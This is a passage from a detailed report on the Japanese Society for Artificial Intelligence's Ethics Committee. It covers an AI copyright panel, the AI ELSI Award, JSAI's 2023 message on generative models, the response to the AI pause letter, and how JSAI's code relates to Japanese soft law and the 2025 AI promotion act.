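1. **Training the model.** Copying a drawing normally requires permission. Here the company's computers only extract patterns from the drawings, so Article 30-4 allows the copying and Aoki gets no payment. The answer could change if Aoki already sold her drawings as a dataset for training AI and the company took them without paying. It would also change if the company meant the generator to reproduce her drawings for people to look at.
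2. **Publishing the poster.** The customer is selling a picture for people to enjoy, so Article 30-4 does not help. The poster infringes Aoki's copyright if it resembles the creative expression in one of her drawings and derives from that drawing. Thick outlines and soft colours are only a style, which copyright does not protect. The same fox in the same pose may well be an infringement. If the customer had seen Aoki's fox, the link is easy to show. It was less clear in 2022 what should happen if the customer had never seen it but the model had trained on it.
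3. **Owning the poster.** Copyright protects human creative expression. A customer who typed a few words and took the first result probably owns no copyright in it, and neither does anyone else. One who planned the composition and reworked the picture may own the result. Aoki has no legal right to credit unless the poster uses her own expression.

The company can therefore train its model lawfully while the customer breaks the law with a picture the model produced. Unlawful copying for training also does not make every later picture an infringement.

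The case for the rule is that a developer cannot realistically negotiate over millions of pictures, and that extracting patterns from a drawing does not replace the experience of looking at it. The case against it is that Aoki may lose commissions to a generator that learned from her work, even if it never copies a drawing. The case for the rule is strong for models that sort or recognise pictures, but weaker for those that make pictures and compete with the people who supplied their training data.

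The committee had anticipated part of this problem. In their 2016 article, Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues asked who should own a model trained on data in which other people hold rights. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act later settled whether a developer may use such data, but not who deserves a share of the proceeds. The Ethical Guidelines require members to respect intellectual property, which doesn't give Aoki much help when the training is legal.

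When JSAI announced the panel, it wrote that people now understood the value and limits of AI more accurately. In August 2022, a picture made with the image generator Midjourney won an art competition, and many more people encountered the question of who deserves credit for such work.

### The AI ELSI Award

Takeda announced the award at the end of the June 2019 session. He wanted to honour social activities as well as research papers, and the committee hoped the winners would help spread discussion of AI's place in society. The award has a Perspective category for ideas about where AI should go and a Practice category for work with an effect on society, including products and fiction.

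The committee first reviews the entries, and a panel that includes outside experts then chooses the winners. In the second round, the panel considered four entries in each category, according to JSAI's *人工知能学会 AI ELSI賞の決定及び表彰式の案内* (2022). Takeda chaired both the panel and the committee, so the outside experts were not fully independent of the people who had drawn up the shortlist.

| Award | Category | Winner | Work |
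|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Perspective | Toshihiro Kamishima | Research on fairness in AI |
| November 2019 | Practice | Kyuri Yamada | The science fiction comic *AI no Idenshi* ("The Gene of AI") |
| February 2022 | Perspective | Arina Tsukada, Mirei Takahashi and HITE-Media | *RE-END*, a book on death, technology and society |
| February 2022 | Practice | The QA4AI consortium | Guidelines on quality assurance for AI products |
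| May 2025 | Special | Kaira Sekiguchi, Yukio Ohsawa and Koichi Hori | Tools for ethical design |

The judges admitted that *RE-END* was not only about AI, but thought that death, which no living person has experienced, brought out how people reason about the ethics of technology. They praised QA4AI for guidelines that engineers with little knowledge of AI could use. Researchers and engineers from universities and companies had written the guidelines on their own initiative, without the government, and updated them often.

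At the first ceremony, the consultant Tatsuya Kurosaka, who had helped judge the entries, gave a lecture on whom ELSI is for. He argued that ethical and legal questions arise when a product spreads through society, not when somebody invents it, and that trial schemes such as regulatory sandboxes help because nobody knows the right answer yet. This conflicts somewhat with Takeda's suggestion in 2017 that researchers list a technology's possible effects when they create it. However, JSAI reported that Kurosaka also thought the line between invention and spread was blurring, which narrows the disagreement.

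The award's third round added the Special Category. Sekiguchi and his colleagues had built Dfrome, a tool that brings ethical questions into the design of products, data and institutions. It had over 800 users and about 1,500 "design trees" when they applied, according to the University of Tokyo's *Project Researcher Kaira Sekiguchi, Professor Yukio Ohsawa and Emeritus Professor Koichi Hori* (2025). These figures don't measure whether the users' designs became more ethical. The team also proposed using ethical AI to design ethical AI, which addresses the part of Ema's 2017 scheme that the guidelines had covered only in Article 9. Hori had been a member of the committee that runs the award, but the university did not mention this or how the judges dealt with it.

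The university correctly dates the award to 29 May 2025, since its Japanese notice went online on 3 June 2025. The committee also held a session at the annual conference on 29 May 2025, *倫理委員会特別企画「2050年の人とAIのあるべき共生社会について考える」* (2025), which Kurihara, Takeda and Nakagawa organised. JSAI lists its report on the selection under 29 May 2026, which is probably the date it posted the report, or else an error in the year.

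### Did the public have a say?

These events were generally easy to attend. JSAI called the 2019 session on research freedom an open one. The first award ceremony took place at a workshop that, unlike the annual conference, was free to attend, according to JSAI's *人工知能学会 合同研究会 2019* (2019). The second ceremony was a free webinar, and anyone could watch the copyright panel on YouTube.

The public had got answers in 2016 and at the January 2020 symposium, but answers were harder to get at these debates. JSAI's reports on the 2019 session and the diversity symposium include no identifiable questions from the audience. The organisers of the diversity symposium suggested a hashtag for comments, but the report does not show whether any panellist replied. The announcement of the copyright panel explained how to watch but not how to send in a question.

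Audience questions may have influenced the committee's choice of subjects. Some people at the May 2017 discussion asked about military uses of AI, and the committee chose AI and security technology for its next conference session, announced in JSAI's *【開催告知】2018年度人工知能学会全国大会 企画セッション「AIに関わる安全保障技術を巡る世界の潮流」* (2018). JSAI did not give the questions as its reason.

JSAI reported no change to the guidelines or its own policy as a result of the 2019 session or the diversity symposium. Hashimoto's 30% was the most specific proposal, and Takeda responded by expressing a hope about future prizes. Neither winner in the next round of prizes worked mainly on diversity. In 2016, people could object to an article of the draft guidelines and see whether the committee rewrote it, but there was no draft to revise in the later debates.

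## Generative AI and the committee's part in Japanese AI governance

On 25 April 2023, ten months after its copyright panel, the committee published a message on its website about "large generative models". These models learn from huge collections of text or images and produce new text or images. The best known was ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI had released in November 2022.

### The society's message on generative models

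The title, *人工知能学会としての大規模生成モデルに対してのメッセージ*, means "A message as JSAI on large generative models". JSAI lists the message among the committee's announcements, but the words "as JSAI" make it the view of the whole society. The committee had issued its 2016 draft code and 2019 fairness statement in its own name.

In *科学研究におけるAI利用と生成AIの衝撃* (2023), presented at a conference on science and technology studies, Makoto Kureha, a lecturer at Yamaguchi University, quoted two sentences of the message, both about academic papers. JSAI took it for granted that the core of a paper must come from the researcher's own creative work, with or without a generative model. It also wanted to encourage researchers to use the models actively to support that work. Kureha did not quote what JSAI asked of other users or of the government.

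Kureha compared this with the rules of two leading journals. *Nature* let authors use generative AI if they disclosed it, but did not accept a model as an author, because a model cannot consent to a paper's contents. *Science* at first treated any use as misconduct, on the grounds that generated text lacks originality. Critics replied that a ban would make access to science less fair. That matters in Japan, where many researchers publish in English as a second language. In November 2023, *Science* relaxed its rule to let authors use the models as an aid if they disclosed this and described their tools and prompts.

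In April, JSAI was encouraging something that *Science* still punished. The two journals' later rules depend mainly on disclosure, whereas JSAI's rule depends on who did the creative work, which is harder for an editor to check.

If a chemist writing a paper on battery materials has a model translate her draft into English, the core of the paper is still hers. The same is true if the model writes the program that analyses her measurements, provided that she chose the question and interprets the result. She has to check the program, because she is responsible for its mistakes. But if the model proposes the hypothesis, plans the experiment and explains the result, and she only approves each step, her paper fails JSAI's standard even if she discloses everything and every result is correct. Few researchers could work this way in April 2023, but many more can now.

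It would be a pity to lose a correct result because a machine thought of it. The standard makes more sense as a rule about credit than about what journals may publish, but the sentences Kureha quoted do not separate the two.

The core matters for understanding as well as for credit. Kureha and the philosopher Minao Kukita warned in 2020 of an "alienation of science", in which people either can no longer understand research or no longer try to. The philosopher Keiichi Noe argued in 2023 that generative AI could replace only "normal science", meaning work within an accepted framework, and could not make the discoveries that overturn one. Even if Noe was right, a model could supply the core of most papers, because most papers are normal science.

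In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano proposed building an AI that would make Nobel-class discoveries in the life sciences by 2050. According to Kureha, the Cabinet Office included this goal in its Moonshot research programme. A paper by a biologist who left the discovery to such an AI would not meet JSAI's standard.

### The call for a pause

A month before JSAI's message, on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories wanted developers to build more powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

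The IEICE, the engineers' institute whose machine learning group had joined the committee in the 2019 fairness statement, took another view. In a statement of 6 June, its president, Katsuhiko Kawazoe (2023), in *President's statement*, made four points:

- It is undesirable to "unthinkingly stop" research and innovation in generative AI. Researchers should follow the consensus of society, anticipate the consequences and continue.
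- People who prepare or buy training data need to check carefully for legal and ethical problems.
- Society and policymakers should discuss how to apply trained models and use their output.
- The IEICE should use its technical expertise to help solve the problems that this research causes, such as output that goes against social consensus.

Almost anyone could accept the first point because it includes the word "unthinkingly". The letter's signatories had given reasons for the pause and limited it to the most powerful systems. With the risks still uncertain, the signatories wanted developers to show that a more powerful system would be safe before training it, whereas Kawazoe wanted research to continue while researchers tried to foresee the harm. His approach suits problems that engineers can find and correct, such as unlawfully copied training data. It offers less protection against a system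 whose abilities surprise its developers, which was one of the signatories' main fears.

JSAI's encouragement to use generative models was consistent with either supporting or opposing the proposed pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories who called for the pause did not ask anyone to stop using existing models, so a supporter could follow JSAI's advice. The pause would also have stopped little work in Japan, where no laboratory was then training such a model.

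In his third point, Kawazoe left the use of models to public debate, though engineers would still check the data and help with problems afterwards. This is somewhat at odds with the 2019 statement, in which the IEICE's own group had agreed that engineers, users and managers must all deal with the risks of machine learning. Japan's Copyright Act already allowed most copying for AI training, but Kawazoe's second point was that there should be ethical checks as well as legal ones.

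The committee had a chance to respond in person at JSAI's annual conference, which opened in Kumamoto on the day of Kawazoe's statement and ran until 9 June, according to JSAI's *2024年定時社員総会（第39回）* (2024). On 21 April, the committee had announced a session there. It announced reports on its 2021 and 2022 conference sessions, but JSAI's list of the committee's announcements includes none on the 2023 session.

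### Codes, soft law and statute

JSAI's texts are a small part of the rules and advice that Japanese AI developers now have. A learned society's code sets out what its members expect of each other. Government soft law steers conduct through guidelines and principles, without legal penalties. A statute, passed by parliament, can create legal duties and give the government powers.

| Text | Who issued it | Whom it addresses | If someone ignores it |
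|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Guidelines, February 2017 | JSAI | Its members | No penalty |
| Draft AI R&D Guidelines, July 2017 | An expert conference under the communications ministry | AI developers | No penalty |
| Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, March 2019 | A council of government ministers | Government, companies and society in general | No penalty |
| AI Guidelines for Business, April 2024 | The communications and industry ministries | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI in their work | No penalty |
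| AI promotion act, May 2025 | Parliament | Government, research bodies, businesses and the public | No fines, but the government can investigate and advise |

The 2017 draft contained nine principles for developers, including transparency, controllability and accountability. The ministry intended it for international discussion. Ken Sakamura recounts in *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit* that Japan had already proposed guidelines for AI research and development at a G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu in 2016. The international discussions that followed led to AI principles from the OECD in May 2019 and the G20 that June.

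The Social Principles are based on the values of human dignity, diversity and sustainability. They also set out seven principles, some of which, such as education and fair competition, concern the whole country more than any one developer.

For companies, the AI Guidelines for Business are the most practical of these texts. The two ministries made them by merging three earlier sets of government guidelines, including the 2017 draft. Tomohiro Ogura, a communications ministry official, presented them at a cloud computing conference in September 2024. In his slides, he distinguished between "analytical AI", which predicts a suitable answer from data, and generative AI, which creates a new one. The 2019 fairness statement was mainly about analytical AI.

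Parliament passed the AI promotion act on 28 May 2025, during JSAI's annual conference. Under the act, the prime minister leads a national AI headquarters, and the government has to draw up a basic plan for AI. Businesses must cooperate with government measures. If someone's use of AI harms people's rights or interests, the government can look into the case and give guidance, but the act does not let it fine anyone.

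Like soft law, the act carries no penalties, but it gives the government a legal basis for its plans, inquiries and requests for cooperation. A ministry's guidelines cannot create legal duties by themselves, though companies have good reason to read them because they indicate what officials regard as careful conduct.

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and one of its engineers, a JSAI member, discovers that it marks women down. Each text matters to somebody different:

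- Under the Ethical Guidelines, the engineer should check the program's results and warn people of the danger. JSAI has no authority over the company.
- Under the AI Guidelines for Business, the company should look for harmful bias and reduce it, but faces no penalty if it does not.
- Under the 2025 act, the government can investigate and advise the company.
- An employer that relies on the rankings may break a much older law. Japan's Equal Employment Opportunity Act forbids sex discrimination in recruitment, whether or not the employer uses AI.

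JSAI's code is the only one of the four that appeals mainly to the engineer's own conscience. This is useful when a company ignores a problem its staff have noticed, but it depends on the engineer having joined the society, which had about 6,100 individual members in March 2026 (JSAI, 2026).

Government soft law leaves room for outside groups to help write the rules. The Science Council of Japan (2025), which represents the country's scientists, recommended more of this in *生成AIを受容・活用する社会の実現に向けて*, whose summary calls for "agile" governance by many parties, open rule-making by the government and enough disclosure by companies. Agile governance means revising rules repeatedly as people learn how a technology works in practice. It suits a field that changes quickly, but favours organisations with enough staff to take part in every revision, which a committee of volunteers may find difficult.

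### Did the committee influence the government?

On 25 January 2021, the committee announced an "AI governance workshop", according to JSAI's news list. AI governance covers the laws, guidelines and company procedures that control how people develop and use AI. Ten days earlier, the industry ministry had published an interim report on the subject, which favoured non-binding guidelines over a general law for AI. The workshop shows that the committee wanted to take part in the debate, but not that officials adopted any of its ideas.

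Better evidence of the committee's influence would be members who also served on government bodies, official documents that cite its texts, or official wording that originated with it. The evidence for shared members is by far the strongest.

Two of the nine members JSAI listed in 2016 later held important policy roles. Matsuo became chair of the government's AI Strategy Council in 2023. He also chaired a study group under it, whose interim report of February 2025 prepared the way for the AI promotion act. Ema belonged to the council that drafted the Social Principles, and in 2023 she joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

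Their appointments do not show that they represented the committee. Matsuo had stopped chairing it in 2018, and the government had other reasons to choose him. In slides for a talk in December 2023, he listed his professorship, his presidency of the Japan Deep Learning Association and his seats on the boards of SoftBank Group and JSAI, but not his years as chair of the Ethics Committee. The government may have wanted the same expertise that JSAI had wanted in 2014.

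The 2025 act's lack of enforcement is weak evidence of Matsuo's influence and even weaker evidence of the committee's. Matsuo had shown a preference for rules without enforcement in 2017, but the industry ministry had already argued for non-binding rules in 2021, before he chaired the council.

The Science Council's informatics committee led the work on the council's recommendation. None of the ten members the council lists for that committee had been on JSAI's Ethics Committee in 2016, so the same few people do not write everything about AI in Japan.

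Kureha cited the committee's 2023 message to show how learned societies were reacting to generative AI. Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks cited the Ethical Guidelines in an essay he wrote soon after the fairness statement. He regarded them, along with the IEEE's guidelines, as universal ethics for researchers, but he thought researchers had three more urgent tasks: to explain the technology accurately, to think about its real dangers, and to face the uncomfortable questions that AI research raises.

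Kureha and Maruyama were both addressing other researchers, so their citations show little about government. The origins of the AI Guidelines for Business are more informative, because the ministries created them by merging three government texts, and JSAI's guidelines were not among the three.

The Ethical Guidelines and the ministry's 2017 draft both deal with safety, privacy and controllability. Japan's proposal at Takamatsu in April 2016 already included all three, and the committee did not present its draft code until June 2016. So the ministry need not have taken them from JSAI, even though JSAI's guidelines came out five months before the ministry's draft. Both groups were also using terms that were common in foreign debates.

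Unusual ideas are easier to trace, and the most unusual in the 2017 guidelines is Article 9's suggestion that AI might become a member of society. The government did not adopt this idea in its Social Principles, which put people at the centre and warned them against depending too much on AI.

In the preamble to its guidelines, JSAI wrote that researchers must listen to the many voices in society and learn from it humbly, whereas the education principle in the Social Principles is mostly about teaching the public to understand AI. JSAI's guidelines also protect people who report misuse, a protection missing from both the seven Social Principles and the ten common principles in the AI Guidelines for Business.

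A committee member could still have changed an official's mind in a meeting without the final text showing it. Minutes recording a committee proposal and the government's response would be stronger evidence than similar vocabulary. The case for influence currently rests on Matsuo and Ema as individuals.

JSAI may have a separate way to influence AI governance through technical standards. Its annual report for 2025 lists work connected with SC 42, the international committee that writes standards for AI. Companies often follow such standards because their customers ask for them, so the standards have more practical force than a code for researchers. However, the SC 42 work belongs to the society as a whole, and there is no sign that the Ethics Committee has used it to promote its guidelines.

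### From the 2025 session to the fortieth anniversary

JSAI's list shows no announcement by the committee between the April 2023 message and January 2025, when it invited entries for the third AI ELSI Award. The ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business during that gap. The committee may have worked in private, but it announced no public event or statement about the guidelines.

The committee became more active in 2025. Its session at the annual conference in May dealt with how people and AI should live together in 2050, a question close to Article 9. In December it held another session, announced on 30 November, at JSAI's joint research meeting. The meeting ran from 1 to 3 December and drew 1,372 people, according to JSAI.

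JSAI turned 40 in 2026. Its annual conference, from 8 to 12 June, included anniversary sessions, such as *40th Anniversary session 3* (2026). On 13 June, the committee announced *人工知能学会設立40周年にあたっての提言* ("Proposals on the 40th anniversary of JSAI's founding") on its website.

The 2026 title uses the word *teigen* ("proposals"), as the Science Council did for its 2025 recommendation on generative AI. Organisations often use this word for advice to government or the public, whereas the Ethical Guidelines are a *shishin*, a guide for the society's own members. The title therefore suggests that JSAI was addressing a wider audience, as it may have done with its 2023 message, but it does not show what the society proposed or whether it still expects the core of a paper to be a researcher's own work.

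JSAI announced no change to the 2017 code with the proposals, and its list, which goes back to August 2021, includes no revision. The articles its members are supposed to follow date from almost six years before ChatGPT.
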